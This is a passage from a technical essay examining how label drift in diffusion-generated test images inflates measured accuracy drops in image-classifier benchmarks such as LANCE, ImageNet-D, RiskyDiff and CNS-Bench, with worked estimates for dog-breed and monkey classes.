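Another photograph suggests that green leaves weren't essential. When LANCE covered the leaves in snow, the probability of "howler monkey" only fell from 98% to 94%. But when the leaves were made orange, apparently in the same photograph, ResNet-50 output "gorilla" with 75% confidence. Orange leaves may be more misleading than white ones, or some green may have shown through the snow. The orange edit may also have tinted the fur or altered the face. A spider monkey is slimmer than a howler and has longer limbs, but a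 fairly small change to the animal could make the two hard to tell apart.

Evidence from real photographs makes the researchers' interpretation plausible. Moayeri and colleagues ranked photographs by how strongly they contained the usual background cues, and found that a ResNet-50 was less accurate on howler monkeys without trees around them. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected real photographs that show a cue but not the object. These misled every classifier in the study trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Classifiers evidently use such cues, but this doesn't establish what happened in any one edited picture.

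A tester could check whether the background or the monkey changed the prediction by pasting the original monkey's pixels over the redrawn one. If ResNet-50 still outputs "spider monkey", the orange leaves are probably responsible. If it returns to "howler monkey", the image model had changed the animal. The outlines needed to cut out the monkey already exist, because Moayeri and colleagues had five people trace the object in every validation photograph of these 15 classes.

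### Dog sleds and the dogs that pull them

In the dog sled pictures, LANCE changed the animals on purpose. The label is "dog sled", so the dogs are part of the context. ResNet-50 gave "dog sled" a probability of 53% for a photograph of huskies pulling a sled, and almost all the rest went to three similar breeds. When LANCE replaced the huskies with schnauzers, "standard schnauzer" received 80% and "dog sled" dropped out of the top five. Breeds that really do pull sleds also made a difference:

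| Edit | "Dog sled" before | "Dog sled" after | Top answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies to malamutes | 52.9% | 6.1% | Malamute (85.7%) |
| Unnamed dogs to Samoyeds | 80.6% | 1.3% | Samoyed (84.1%) |
| Unnamed dogs to malamutes | 80.6% | 40.1% | Dog sled (40.1%) |

Prabhu and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on the breed of the dogs to recognise a dog sled. However, these pictures contain both a sled and dogs, ImageNet has classes for both, and the classifier must divide 100% probability among all 1,000 classes. "Dog sled" and "malamute" are both correct descriptions of a picture of malamutes pulling a sled, but the test accepts only "dog sled" and counts "malamute" as an error.

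In the published probabilities, the dog breeds in the top five received 93.91% after the change from huskies to malamutes, which leaves 6.09% for all other classes. "Dog sled" had 6.07%, so if the classifier couldn't choose those breeds, it would give "dog sled" 99.7%. The same calculation gives 83% for the first Samoyed picture. In both cases, ResNet-50 had mostly switched to naming the dogs but still ranked "dog sled" far above anything else that wasn't a dog. It may not have recognised the sled, since a team of dogs on snow could be enough for it to predict "dog sled". Moayeri and colleagues show a heat map for this class that highlights the dogs.

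Counting an answer as correct if the label is among the classifier's top five guesses reduces this problem. ResNet-50's top-five accuracy across all the LANCE images fell by 2.9 percentage points, about half the drop in its ordinary accuracy. But an answer can also count as correct under this measure when the classifier confuses two kinds of monkey, so it would be a poor choice for testing fine-grained classes.

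The last row of the table may show breed drift. LANCE tried to generate malamutes, but ResNet-50 gave "malamute" only 2%, "Eskimo dog" 39% and "Siberian husky" 19%. Either the image model drew another breed of sled dog or the classifier confused the breeds. Which of these happened doesn't matter in a test of dog sleds, but in a test of malamutes it would determine whether the label was correct.

### How much of the drop could be drift

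Every classifier that Prabhu and colleagues tested was less accurate on the LANCE images:

| Classifier | Original photographs | LANCE images | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86% | 74.01% | 5.9 |
| ViT-B | 85.42% | 79.00% | 6.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42% | 81.18% | 4.2 |
| CLIP | 56.25% | 48.27% | 8.0 |

Rebuilding the photographs without an edit hardly changed these accuracies, so the drops come from the edits. But the drops combine all five kinds of edit, and the paper doesn't give the accuracy for background edits alone.

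The researchers asked 15 people from outside the project to check a random sample of 50 images, ten for each kind of edit. The raters found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases overall and 93% for background edits. Background edits also scored lowest for making the requested change, partly because the image model sometimes altered the wrong region.

Prabhu and colleagues don't use the 95% figure to correct the accuracies, but the formula for measured accuracy allows a rough correction. If 5% of the LANCE images are out-of-class and ResNet-50 never outputs the old label for them, its accuracy on the other 95% is 0.7401/0.95, or 77.9%. Under these assumptions, the context effect is about 2 points, and label drift accounts for the other 3.9 points of the drop.

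The result depends heavily on the drift share:

| Assumed drift share | ResNet-50's accuracy on the remaining images | Context effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.0% | 5.9 |
| 2% | 75.5% | 4.3 |
| 5% | 77.9% | 2.0 |
| 7.3% | 79.8% | 0.0 |
| 10% | 82.2% | −2.4 |

A sample of 50 images is too small to distinguish between these rows. If three of the 50 were out-of-class, the 95% confidence interval for the drift share would run from about 1% to 17%. The ten background edits provide even less information. ResNet-50 might also still output the old label for some out-of-class images. If it does so for 20% of them, a drift share of 5% leaves a context effect of 3 points.

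The question was lenient because a label can be plausible without being correct, especially when it appears beside the picture and the original photograph, as it did here. Someone who doesn't know monkeys might well accept "howler monkey" as a plausible label for a spider monkey. Since 54 of the 781 LANCE images were edits of howler monkeys, a random sample of 50 would contain only three or four. On the other hand, some of the 5% may be disagreements about images whose labels were correct.

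Even if we knew exactly what share of the edited images had drifted labels, a context effect of 2 points would be uncertain. The published accuracies are consistent with 576 original photographs and 781 edited ones. If the images were independent, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 2.3 points.

The mix of classes may also have contributed to the drop, as in the example with buses and terriers. LANCE produced more usable edits for some classes than for others, so the edited set has 125 swimming caps but only 14 space bars. Prabhu and colleagues report that edited swimming caps were especially hard for the classifiers.

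### Masking out the background

Malik and colleagues tested directly whether LANCE alters the object. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each of 500 classes, and had LANCE change the backgrounds. They then blanked out the background in both the originals and the LANCE images and ran the same seven classifiers again. If LANCE had changed only the backgrounds, the two masked sets would have been almost identical. These are the average accuracies:

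| | Original photographs | LANCE images | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 97.71% | 85.38% | 12.3 |
| Background masked out | 84.35% | 71.57% | 12.8 |

Masking the background didn't reduce the difference. With it masked, every classifier did worse on the LANCE images, by 11.0 to 15.3 points. Malik and colleagues take this as proof that LANCE had distorted the objects, and they also show pictures where the distortion is visible.

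Errors in the masks could explain some of the difference. A bad mask can cut off an animal's head or leave only a patch of grass, and a classifier would then fail even if LANCE had not changed the animal. The researchers made their masks for the original photographs with FastSAM, a segmentation model, and kept only photographs that it had outlined very accurately. They don't say how they made the masks for the LANCE images. If they reused the original outlines, any animal that had moved or changed size would no longer fit its outline. If they ran FastSAM again, it probably made more mistakes, because nobody had selected the LANCE images for accurate masks.

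Another of their results helps estimate how large such errors could be. Malik and colleagues ran FastSAM on images from their own method, ObjectCompose, which is designed to leave the object where it was. They scored each new outline against the old one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. Among images whose backgrounds they had repainted from a caption of the photograph, 10.5% scored below 0.4. If the LANCE masks had failed as often, and every failure had turned an otherwise correct answer into a wrong one, masked accuracy would have fallen by about 9 points (0.105 × 84.35%). Some of the low scores may reflect real changes, such as a second animal in the new background, so this is closer to an upper estimate.

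Malik and colleagues could have measured the mask errors by also running the masking test on their own images, where any large drop would have come mostly from the masks. Without this control, the 12.8 points may overstate how much LANCE alters objects. The test is still fairly good evidence that LANCE does alter them, especially alongside the example pictures.

The test also can't separate label drift from within-class shift, such as a howler monkey that has a badly drawn face but is still a howler monkey. If the masks were perfect, every extra error came from an out-of-class image, and the classifiers never gave such images the old label, the drift share would be about 15%. The human check suggests about 5%, but it covered different classes and all five kinds of edit.

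### Repainting around the object

ObjectCompose is meant to avoid these problems by repainting only what lies outside the object's outline. FastSAM draws the outline, guided by the class name, and an inpainting version of Stable Diffusion fills in the rest from a prompt. Because Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, it may blur some fine details of the object, but nothing in the process should turn a howler into a spider monkey.

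Malik and colleagues began with about 30,000 ImageNet validation photographs that a group of classifiers mostly got right. They halved this number by removing photographs without a clear boundary between object and background, such as one of a mountain tent with a mountain behind it. Of the rest, 5,505 photographs from 582 classes had accurate outlines, and the 1,000 photographs in the LANCE comparison come from this set.

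Accuracy still fell when the object stayed fixed. For the same 1,000 photographs and seven classifiers, the average drops were:

| Source of the ObjectCompose background | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A prompt with only the class name | 3.0 |
| A caption of the original photograph | 6.6 |
| A prompt for a coloured background | 14.3 |
| A prompt for a textured background | 16.2 |
| A search for backgrounds that mislead a classifier | 76.1 |

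The colour and texture figures each come from the worst of four prompts. On the full set of photographs, the four texture prompts lowered accuracy by 9.3 to 18.0 points, depending on which was used. For the caption row, the prompt was a caption of the original photograph, so the new background was meant to be roughly the scene that was already there. Accuracy still fell by 6.6 points, which suggests that repainting itself lowers accuracy, perhaps because the new scene lacks some of the real one's cues or fits the object less well.

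The class-name row has a different problem, because a prompt such as "This is a picture of a goldfish" encourages the image generator to put signs of a goldfish into the background. When Malik and colleagues hid the object and showed CLIP models only the background, the models identified the class in 20.1% of the original photographs, 34.6% of the repainted ones and only 6.3% of those with coloured backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy on whole pictures rose by 4.2 points when the prompt contained just the class name. A test like this would underestimate the effect of losing the usual background, because the new background also contains clues to the class.

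The model can also extend the object past its outline. This happened mainly with small objects, when the prompt contained little besides the class name. Malik and colleagues chose photographs with large objects and widened the outlines slightly, by 6 pixels in their example. A tester working with breeds should look for extensions, since a retriever with a husky's tail no longer fairly represents its breed. A prompt that describes the place without naming the dog should make such extensions less likely.

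Choosing large objects probably also makes the measured drops smaller. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that ImageNet photographs with small or off-centre objects tend to have stronger cues in the background. Moayeri and colleagues found that most of the objects in their 15 classes were small and off-centre. ObjectCompose therefore leaves out many of the photographs whose backgrounds would help a classifier most.

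### ImageNet-E: animals only

Before LANCE and ObjectCompose, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *ImageNet-E*, a benchmark of 373 animal classes, including dogs, wild cats and primates. They took 4,352 ImageNet photographs with existing outlines and made 11 altered versions of each. Five versions change the background, and the other six change the animal's size, position or direction.

To repaint a background, they add noise to the photograph and have a diffusion model remove it in 50 steps. After each step, they put the animal back:

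new picture = M × original animal + (1 − M) × repainted background

M is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it, and the original animal has the same noise level as the rest of the picture at that step. Repeating this at every step lets the background blend in around the animal, whose original pixels are restored at the end. The method steers the background towards simpler or more complex textures using a measure of detail based on the strength of the frequencies in the picture. It uses no text prompt, so no word like "snow" can affect the breed.

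More complex backgrounds lowered accuracy by 9.23 points on average. ResNet-50's accuracy fell 13.35 points, from 92.69% to 79.34%. As a control, Li and colleagues also added and removed the noise without steering the background, which lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.97 points. That leaves about 11.4 points for the change in texture. For the newer ConvNeXt-B, the same subtraction leaves about 4.2 points.

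ResNet-50 got worse at naming animals whose pixels hadn't changed, which is good evidence that a background alone can lower accuracy on fine-grained animal classes. Some of the pictures may also have become harder for people, because a busy texture can camouflage an animal, as Malik and colleagues noticed in their own images. In Metzen and colleagues' terms, such a picture has a higher baseline risk, although its label is still true.

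How far accuracy drops depends heavily on which photographs the testers choose. When Malik and colleagues applied the ImageNet-E method to their own 1,000 photographs, complex backgrounds lowered average accuracy by only 2.5 points, and ResNet-50's by 3.1. They had kept photographs that classifiers already got right, with large objects and clear outlines, so a new background had less chance of changing the answer. A drop of 14 points in one paper and 9 in another therefore doesn't show which method makes harder backgrounds, unless both used the same photographs and classifiers.

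### What a fixed animal leaves out

Keeping the animal's pixels fixed also keeps its pose and the light on it. If a tester takes a photo of a golden retriever lying on a sofa under a warm lamp and repaints the room as a snowy field, the dog still lies as it did on the sofa, with yellowish light on its coat and no snow on its paws. A classifier might fail because the picture looks odd, and the tester could mistake this for an effect of snow. Blending helps somewhat. Li and colleagues measured the statistical distance between their images and real ImageNet photographs, where lower means closer. Their images with randomly swapped backgrounds scored 15.57, compared with 34.99 for an earlier cut-and-paste benchmark. But this distance compares whole collections of images, so it could be low even if the light on many of the animals were wrong.

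A setting can change how the animal itself looks. Snow sticks to fur, hides legs and reflects bluish light onto a dog's belly. A method that keeps the animal's pixels unchanged can't include these effects, so it measures only the effect of the surroundings. LANCE can in principle include them because it redraws the whole picture, but then somebody has to check that the animal is still the same species.

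Neither ObjectCompose nor ImageNet-E reports an accuracy drop for snow. They test colours, textures, repainted versions of the original scene, and backgrounds swapped between photographs or designed to mislead. A tester could prompt ObjectCompose for a snowy field and compare the result with a repainted lawn behind the same dog. Both pictures would have the same slightly wrong light and traces of repainting, so comparing them would give a fairer estimate of the snow's effect than comparing the snowy picture with the untouched photograph.

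## ImageNet-D and RiskyDiff: what happens when only hard images are kept

ImageNet-D contains only images that several classifiers had already got wrong, whereas most of the benchmarks described so far mix easy and hard images. This selection makes the test harder but also raises the share of false labels.

### Building ImageNet-D

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) paired each of 113 classes with each of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, in prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field" and "A backpack made of leather". Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated the images from these prompts, and the requested class became the label, as usual.

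ImageNet-D then kept only the images that four classifiers, called surrogate models, all got wrong. The surrogates were three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50. After people checked the remaining images, the benchmark had 4,835: 3,764 with unusual backgrounds, 498 with unusual textures and 573 with unusual materials.

None of ImageNet-D's 113 classes is a fine-grained animal class. All of them also appear in ObjectNet, a set of photographs that people took of things in their own homes. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) left out living things and chose household objects that were "not too similar to one another". *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists 104 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, where "mouse" is a computer mouse and "teddy" is a toy. A few of these are still similar, such as soup bowl and mixing bowl, or cup and coffee mug. ImageNet-D therefore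 provides no evidence about dog breeds, but a tester could select hard images of them in the same way.

### What the accuracy drops measure

All 25 models that Zhang and colleagues tested did much worse on ImageNet-D than on ImageNet photographs. These are five of them:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.66% | 12.64% | 55.02 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.67% | 9.27% | 59.40 |
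| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 67.95% | 21.90% | 46.05 |
| LLaVa | 79.32% | 49.65% | 29.67 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 71.96% | 16.81 |

LLaVa and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about pictures, had the easier task of choosing between the requested class and the wrong class that CLIP had found most likely. Guessing would score 50%, so LLaVa did no better than chance.

The selection itself lowers the scores, so these drops aren't context effects. Before selection, the largest CLIP surrogate correctly classified 95.79% of the images with new backgrounds, compared with 74.64% of ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues also selected shared failures from ordinary ImageNet photographs, whose scenes nobody had changed. CLIP (ViT-B/16) scored 11.09% on those, about half its score on ImageNet-D. They conclude that generated images are about as good as photographs for finding failures that carry over to new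 models. That seems right, but it also means that a low score on ImageNet-D is weak evidence of how much a new background matters.

### Why shared failures collect false labels

In an invented example, 5% of 1,000 generated images are out-of-class, meaning they don't show the requested class. For 90% of these images, none of the surrogates outputs the requested class. The same is true for only 10% of the valid images, which do show it.

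| | Generated | Kept as shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Valid images | 950 | 95 |
| Out-of-class images | 50 | 45 |
| All images | 1,000 | 140 |

Out-of-class images make up 45 of the 140 kept, or 32%, so selection has raised the drift share more than sixfold. In general,

drift share after selection = d·m / (d·m + (1 − d)·v)

where d is the drift share before selection, m is the fraction of out-of-class images that all the surrogates miss, and v is the fraction of valid images that they all miss.

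More accurate surrogates make the problem worse. If only 2% of the valid images fooled every surrogate, 19 valid images would remain alongside the 45 out-of-class ones, and 70% of the remaining images would be out of class.

The surrogates for ImageNet-D were accurate in this sense. One of them missed only 4.21% of the images with new backgrounds, so at most 4.21% were missed by all four. If 1% of the images with new backgrounds were out-of-class and all four surrogates missed the same 90% of these, at least 21% of the shared failures would have had false labels before anyone checked them.

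Zhang and colleagues tried one to eight surrogates. The more they used, the worse new models did on the selected images, although the decline slowed after four. They read this as a sign that the test set was getting harder. A rising share of false labels would have the same effect, because each extra surrogate removes some of the remaining valid images by classifying them correctly, but removes few of the out-of-class ones.

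When several models misclassify the same image, this is therefore weak evidence that they share a weakness. If a picture labelled "golden retriever" shows a husky, five good classifiers will all output "husky" and be counted as wrong. Metzen and colleagues could cite one classifier's recognition of nearly all their generated minivans as evidence that the generator had drawn minivans. ImageNet-D discards every image that a surrogate model classifies correctly, so the surrogates can't provide this evidence for the images it keeps.

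### What reviewers find among apparent failures

Real photographs show the same pattern. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues had five people review all 676 apparent mistakes that a leading classifier made on a set of ImageNet photographs. In 298 cases (44%), the classifier's answer was right or unclear, or the label was at fault. The other 378 were real mistakes, and the reviewers considered about 41% of them obvious to anyone who understood the classes.

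*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) is closer to ImageNet-D in design. It collected 13,925 images, mostly real photographs, for which CLIP misclassified all 324 zoomed versions. It then removed 2,945 of them (21%) because the picture was unusable, the label was doubtful or the class overlapped with another. The paper estimates that 14.7% of the remaining labels are still wrong.

If a benchmark keeps only the items that a very capable model fails, almost all of them can be faulty. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), reviewers examined 250 physics answers from GPT-5.6 Sol that automatic graders had rejected. They traced 143 rejections to errors in the benchmark, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model. *RankJudge* (2026), a generated benchmark for language models that judge conversations, leaves out its hardest items because a human audit found that faulty labels were concentrated among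 them.

Hard images don't always have bad labels, though. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that in its new test set for CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes, the images that no model classified correctly were all valid and recognisable. If hardly any labels are false to begin with, selecting hard images can concentrate only a few false labels.

### Could the human check catch a wrong breed?

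Graduate students first checked the ImageNet-D images, and Zhang and colleagues then measured label quality on Mechanical Turk. Workers saw an image with the name and definition of the requested class. They said whether they could recognise an object of that class in the image, and whether the object shown could be used as one. The researchers included control images, such as a ladle presented as a chair, to catch careless workers. Workers who passed these controls reached 91.09% agreement on a sample of ImageNet-D.

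This is a sensible check for backpacks and teapots, which nearly everyone can recognize. The second question lets similar objects through, since a mixing bowl can serve as a soup bowl, and it makes no sense for dogs. A worker would probably accept a Great Pyrenees labelled "kuvasz", another large white breed, and the ladle wouldn't reveal the problem. Vasudevan and colleagues avoided crowd workers because non-experts often struggle to judge such cases.

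After selection, the share of images with false labels depends heavily on how much the checker knows. In the invented example, if a careful checker rejects 95% of the out-of-class images and 2% of the valid ones, about 2% of the remaining images have false labels. If the checker catches only 30% of the wrong breeds, that share is about 25%.

Selecting hard images and then checking them works well for familiar objects. A careful checker looks at 140 images instead of 1,000 and finds 93 real failures. Barbu and colleagues, by contrast, needed 5,982 workers to take 95,824 photographs and had to discard about 48% of them.

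An experiment with extra training data suggests that many of ImageNet-D's labels are correct. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 further on generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly, and its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. Training on the same number of additional ImageNet photographs raised it only to 10.4%. Correctly labelled training images would be unlikely to help this much if most of the test labels were wrong.

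Some drift may remain, and it would matter most for the best models. Suppose 9% of the images are out-of-class. That figure is borrowed from the workers' disagreement rate, which doesn't measure false labels. If ResNet-101 never outputs the requested class on those images, its accuracy on the rest is 13.9% instead of 12.6%, which hardly changes its drop. Under the same assumption, MiniGPT-4's accuracy rises from 72.0% to 79.0%, and its drop shrinks from 16.8 points to 9.8. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many images the checkers rejected, which would have been the best available evidence of how many drifted images the selection had collected.

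### Steering the generator towards failures

A tester can steer the generator towards images that a classifier gets wrong, instead of generating many images and keeping the failures. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, warn that steering can produce images that no longer match their labels. In their view, ordinary generation mostly produces the right class for common objects, but steering leads to rare and difficult cases in which the class may change. In one of their examples, the picture that an earlier method, AdvDiffuser, made for the label "cat" looks more like a tiger.

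RiskyDiff, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses a generator that takes both a class name and the embedding of a picture. It calculates the average and spread of the embeddings of real photographs of the class, then draws new embeddings at random from around that average. A small network predicts which of these will lead to images that the target classifier gets wrong, and RiskyDiff uses only those.

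The steering takes place during denoising. At each step, RiskyDiff estimates the finished picture x and changes the predicted noise in the direction that increases

S = loss(f(x), y) + λ · h(x) · t

The first term is the loss of the target classifier f on the requested class y, so increasing it makes the classifier less likely to output y. In the second term, h(x) is the picture's CLIP embedding and t is the CLIP embedding of the class name. Their product is higher when the picture fits the name better, and λ sets the weight of this term. A separate number, s, sets the overall strength of the steering.

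The two terms conflict most for fine-grained classes. When the target classifier is good at telling breeds apart, generating an image of another breed is an effective way to stop it from outputting "golden retriever". The CLIP term should penalize this, but like the class filter of ImageNet*, it compares the image with only one class name.

### Did RiskyDiff keep the class?

In every comparison, RiskyDiff caused more errors in its target classifiers than two earlier methods did. With ResNet-50 as the target on ImageNet, the error rate was 71.5% for RiskyDiff, 65.1% for AdvDiffuser and 12.5% for AdvDiff. Yu and colleagues wrote their own version of AdvDiffuser because its code wasn't public.

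Yu and colleagues don't report how often their images kept the requested class. As evidence, they offer example pictures, their own inspection and the effect of adding the images to a classifier's training data. On PACS, which has seven classes in four visual styles, ResNet-50's accuracy on new styles rose from 77.7% to 81.4% with RiskyDiff images, but fell to 74.2% with AdvDiffuser images and 74.4% with AdvDiff images. They attribute such falls to false labels. However, images from RiskyDiff's own generator without any steering also lowered accuracy to 74.4%, and they say ordinary generation mostly gets the class right, so something other than false labels can evidently cause a fall of this size.

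Their tests on other classifiers allow a rough check. These are the error rates on images made to mislead ResNet-50:

| Dataset | ResNet-50 (target) | DenseNet-121 | EfficientNet-B2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | 40.2% | 12.7% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 71.5% | 42.6% | 40.2% | 39.0% |

NICO++ has 60 mostly broad classes, such as "cat" and "airplane". ViT-B/16 output the requested class for 93.6% of those images and another class for the remaining 6.4%. If it gives the requested class to 20% of images that don't show that class, the drift share is at most 8% (6.4/0.8). The same calculation for ImageNet, which has 120 dog breeds, gives a limit of about 49%. The true figure could be far lower, but these results don't show that drift between breeds is rare.

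The calculation doesn't favour RiskyDiff over the earlier methods either. On NICO++, the lowest error rates for AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff images were 7.8% and 7.4%, close to RiskyDiff's 6.4%, so the tiger-like cat may not be typical of the images AdvDiffuser generates.

A stronger CLIP term lowered the error rate considerably. With s = 10 on NICO++, the rate was 41.3% without the term, 40.2% at λ = 0.0001 (the setting Yu and colleagues chose) and 15.9% at λ = 0.1. Some of the errors that disappeared may have come from images of the wrong class, and others from difficult but valid images that the CLIP term made more typical. When the researchers raised s above 20, they noticed many more images that no longer fitted their class, including a strange-looking airplane.

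Counting the faulty images RiskyDiff produces at each value of λ would show which explanation is right. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), a study of how people and models name altered objects, checked 100 pairs of images and found 18 in which the intended change had failed or something else about the object had changed too. Someone could do the same for RiskyDiff in an afternoon, although the dog classes would need someone who knows breeds.

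## CNS-Bench: label drift as the snow gets heavier

CNS-Bench reports how often label drift occurs, which RiskyDiff does not. Dünkel and colleagues gradually increased the strength of a change, such as snow, and checked whether the images still showed the requested class. The share of images that no longer clearly showed it rose from 0.4% at the weakest setting to 29% at the strongest.

### One dog in more and more snow

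Most generated tests compare pictures with snow to pictures without it. Real snow ranges from a light dusting to drifts that half bury a dog, and a classifier that works in a dusting may fail in deep snow. CNS-Bench therefore applies each change at six strengths, from 0 (no change) to 2.5. It covers six kinds of weather or dirty air, including heavy snow and fog, and eight visual styles, including cartoons and pencil sketches.

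Dünkel and colleagues made the images with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and a learned word for each class, as in ImageNet*. To control the strength, they used LoRA adapters, which are small sets of numbers that modify a generator's weights:

modified weights = original weights + s × adapter

where s is the strength. They trained 1,400 adapters, one for each combination of 100 classes and 14 changes. The training uses the generator's noise predictions for the class alone, such as "golden retriever", and for the class with the change, such as "golden retriever in heavy snow". The adapter learns to push the generator's output towards the snowy version. Each series of six images starts from the same random noise, so it should show one dog in more and more snow.

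The adapter learns everything that distinguishes the two prompts, which may be more than snow. If the generator tends to give retrievers in snow a greyer coat, the adapter learns that too, and a higher s strengthens both the snow and the grey coat. This is partly deliberate, because CNS-Bench uses separate adapters for each class to capture the features that accompany a change in the real world, which could include snow on a dog's fur.

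Leopards are at obvious risk of label drift because "leopard in heavy snow" is close to "snow leopard", another of the 100 classes. A learned word for the leopard should reduce this risk, but the paper doesn't report how often, if ever, a leopard became a snow leopard.

#### Why the adapter starts late

The generator takes 100 steps to make an image, and the adapter is off for the first 25. Large features form in these early steps, so the animal's pose and outline stay much the same at every adapter strength.

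*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) illustrates the effect of timing with a version of Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers added noise to an image and had the model regenerate it from a caption. With almost pure noise, the model overwrote the original. With somewhat less noise, it changed the image to fit the caption but kept its structure.

A late start therefore probably protects a dog's outline better than its breed, because the adapter is on when the small details form.

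CNS-Bench's adapters build on Concept Sliders, a method with known problems at high strengths. *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025) compared edited images with their originals and found that Concept Sliders and another method, MARBLE, either changed the image unevenly as the strength rose or substantially changed the subject's identity in strong edits. Dünkel and colleagues modified Concept Sliders for CNS-Bench, so this result may not fully apply to it.

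### Counting the images that left their class

The 100 classes include 15 dog breeds, among them the Siberian husky, golden retriever, collie and border collie. They also include the whippet and the Italian greyhound, which look very alike. Classifiers still choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including breeds outside the 100, such as the malamute.

To measure drift, Dünkel and colleagues generated 20 starting images for each class and applied heavy snow and cartoon style to each, which gave 4,000 series. They then removed series whose unchanged starting image matched the class name poorly or was misclassified, which left 2,966. The counts therefore exclude most errors that the adapters didn't cause. The remaining starting images are probably unusually clear, though, and may be less prone to drift.

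The researchers then set aside the easy images and counted them as in class without having anyone look at them. An easy image had to match its class name well according to CLIP. It also had to be classified correctly by a classifier built on DINOv2, a model trained on unlabeled images, and by at least one of three ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

Two annotators labeled each of the about 2,700 hard images that remained as "class", "partly class" or "not class". An image counted as out of class if either annotator chose "not class". Otherwise, it counted as in class if at least one chose "class", and partly in class if both chose "partly class".

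| Strength | Hard images | Hard images judged in class | In class, out of all 2,966 | No longer clearly in class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 | 26 | 2,955 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 153 | 93 | 2,906 | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 487 | 261 | 2,740 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 823 | 355 | 2,498 | 15.8% |
| 2.5 | 1,237 | 381 | 2,110 | 28.9% |

Doubling the snow strength from 1 to 2 made the loss almost eight times as large. Because the same starting images appear at every strength, this is good evidence that stronger changes cause more drift.

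The change is often hard to see at low strengths, so a tester can't simply use those. In a separate check of the finished benchmark, people could clearly identify the change in 24% of images at strength 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. A tester who wants clearly visible snow has to accept more label drift or find a way to remove it.

The annotators also judged 1,116 of the hard images, or 41%, to be in class. An image can therefore be hard for classifiers or CLIP without having drifted.

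#### How much of the 29% is snow?

The 29% loss rate covers snow and cartoon style together, and the paper doesn't give separate counts. The researchers applied each change separately to every starting image, so each accounts for 1,483 of the 2,966 images. The 856 images lost at strength 2.5 equal 58% of 1,483, so the loss rates for snow and cartoon style must add up to 58%.

Cartoon style probably caused more of the loss than snow did. On the finished benchmark, the classifiers' accuracy fell several times as much in cartoon style as in snow. If cartoon style accounted for four-fifths of the lost images, the loss rates would be about 46% for cartoon style and 12% for snow. The four-fifths figure is a guess, but a 29% loss rate is likely too high for snow alone.

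The figure also combines "partly class" with "not class", which the researchers plot separately without giving numbers. The instructions give a ladybird without its black spots as an example of "partly class", and an unrecognisable saxophone and a hammerhead shark with no hammerhead features as examples of "not class". So in some of the lost images, the object has lost its shape rather than changed into another class. These images lower a classifier's score just as a changed species does, because no classifier could reasonably output the requested class.

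#### Would the annotators notice a different breed?

The annotators were graduate students. They saw one real photograph of each class, and the instructions recommended an image search for unfamiliar classes. They were supposed to choose "not class" only if the image clearly didn't show the class. A malamute labelled "Siberian husky" has most of a husky's features, so many people would probably choose "class" or "partly class". If one annotator chose "class" and another chose "partly class", the image counted as in class.

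The automatic step may have been better at spotting such a swap. A classifier that knows both breeds would output "malamute", so the image would be classed as hard and sent to the annotators. But the annotators would make the final decision, so the counts probably underestimate changes of breed.

Other evidence suggests that fine-grained classes are more vulnerable to strong edits. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* tests methods that add noise to real photographs and regenerate them as extra training data. The strength of an edit, from 0 to 1, is the share of the noising steps applied before regeneration. At high strength, generators without extra training on birds or aircraft often produced distorted images or plausible ones of the wrong kind. The researchers therefore used a strength of 0.1 for these generators and 0.9 for ones they had trained further.

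They also tested the methods on photographs of animals, plants and fungi, which they sorted into finer or coarser classes. Adding images from a method called Diff-Mix changed a classifier's accuracy as follows:

| Classes | Number of classes | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 810 | −4.8 |
| Families | 339 | −2.8 |
| Orders | 123 | +0.5 |

CNS-Bench attributes the losses to generated images that have wrong details or even show the wrong thing. An image of the wrong species can still show the right order, which would explain why the losses disappeared with coarser classes. The evidence is indirect, because accuracy after training depends on more than correct labels.

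### A filter with four parts

The finished benchmark needed an automatic filter, because Dünkel and colleagues had generated 420,000 images. Their filter combines four checks:

- The image should match the caption "A picture of a" followed by the class name, according to CLIP.
- It should also match a caption that adds the change, such as "in heavy snow".
- Its CLIP embedding should be similar to that of the unchanged starting image.
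- Its DINOv2 embedding should be similar to that of the starting image.

The filter discards an image that fails at least two of its four checks. A valid picture of a dog half covered in snow might fail the check against the plain caption but pass the other three, so the filter would keep it.

The researchers compared this filter with one that uses only CLIP's match to a caption:

| | Out-of-class images caught | Valid images thrown away |
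|---|---|---|
| CLIP caption filter | 90% | 36% |
| Four-part filter | 88% | 12% |

The four-part filter catches almost as many out-of-class images and wrongly discards a third as many valid ones. It may do somewhat worse in practice, because the researchers appear to have chosen its thresholds on the same labelled images they used to test it, and those images cover only two of the 14 changes.

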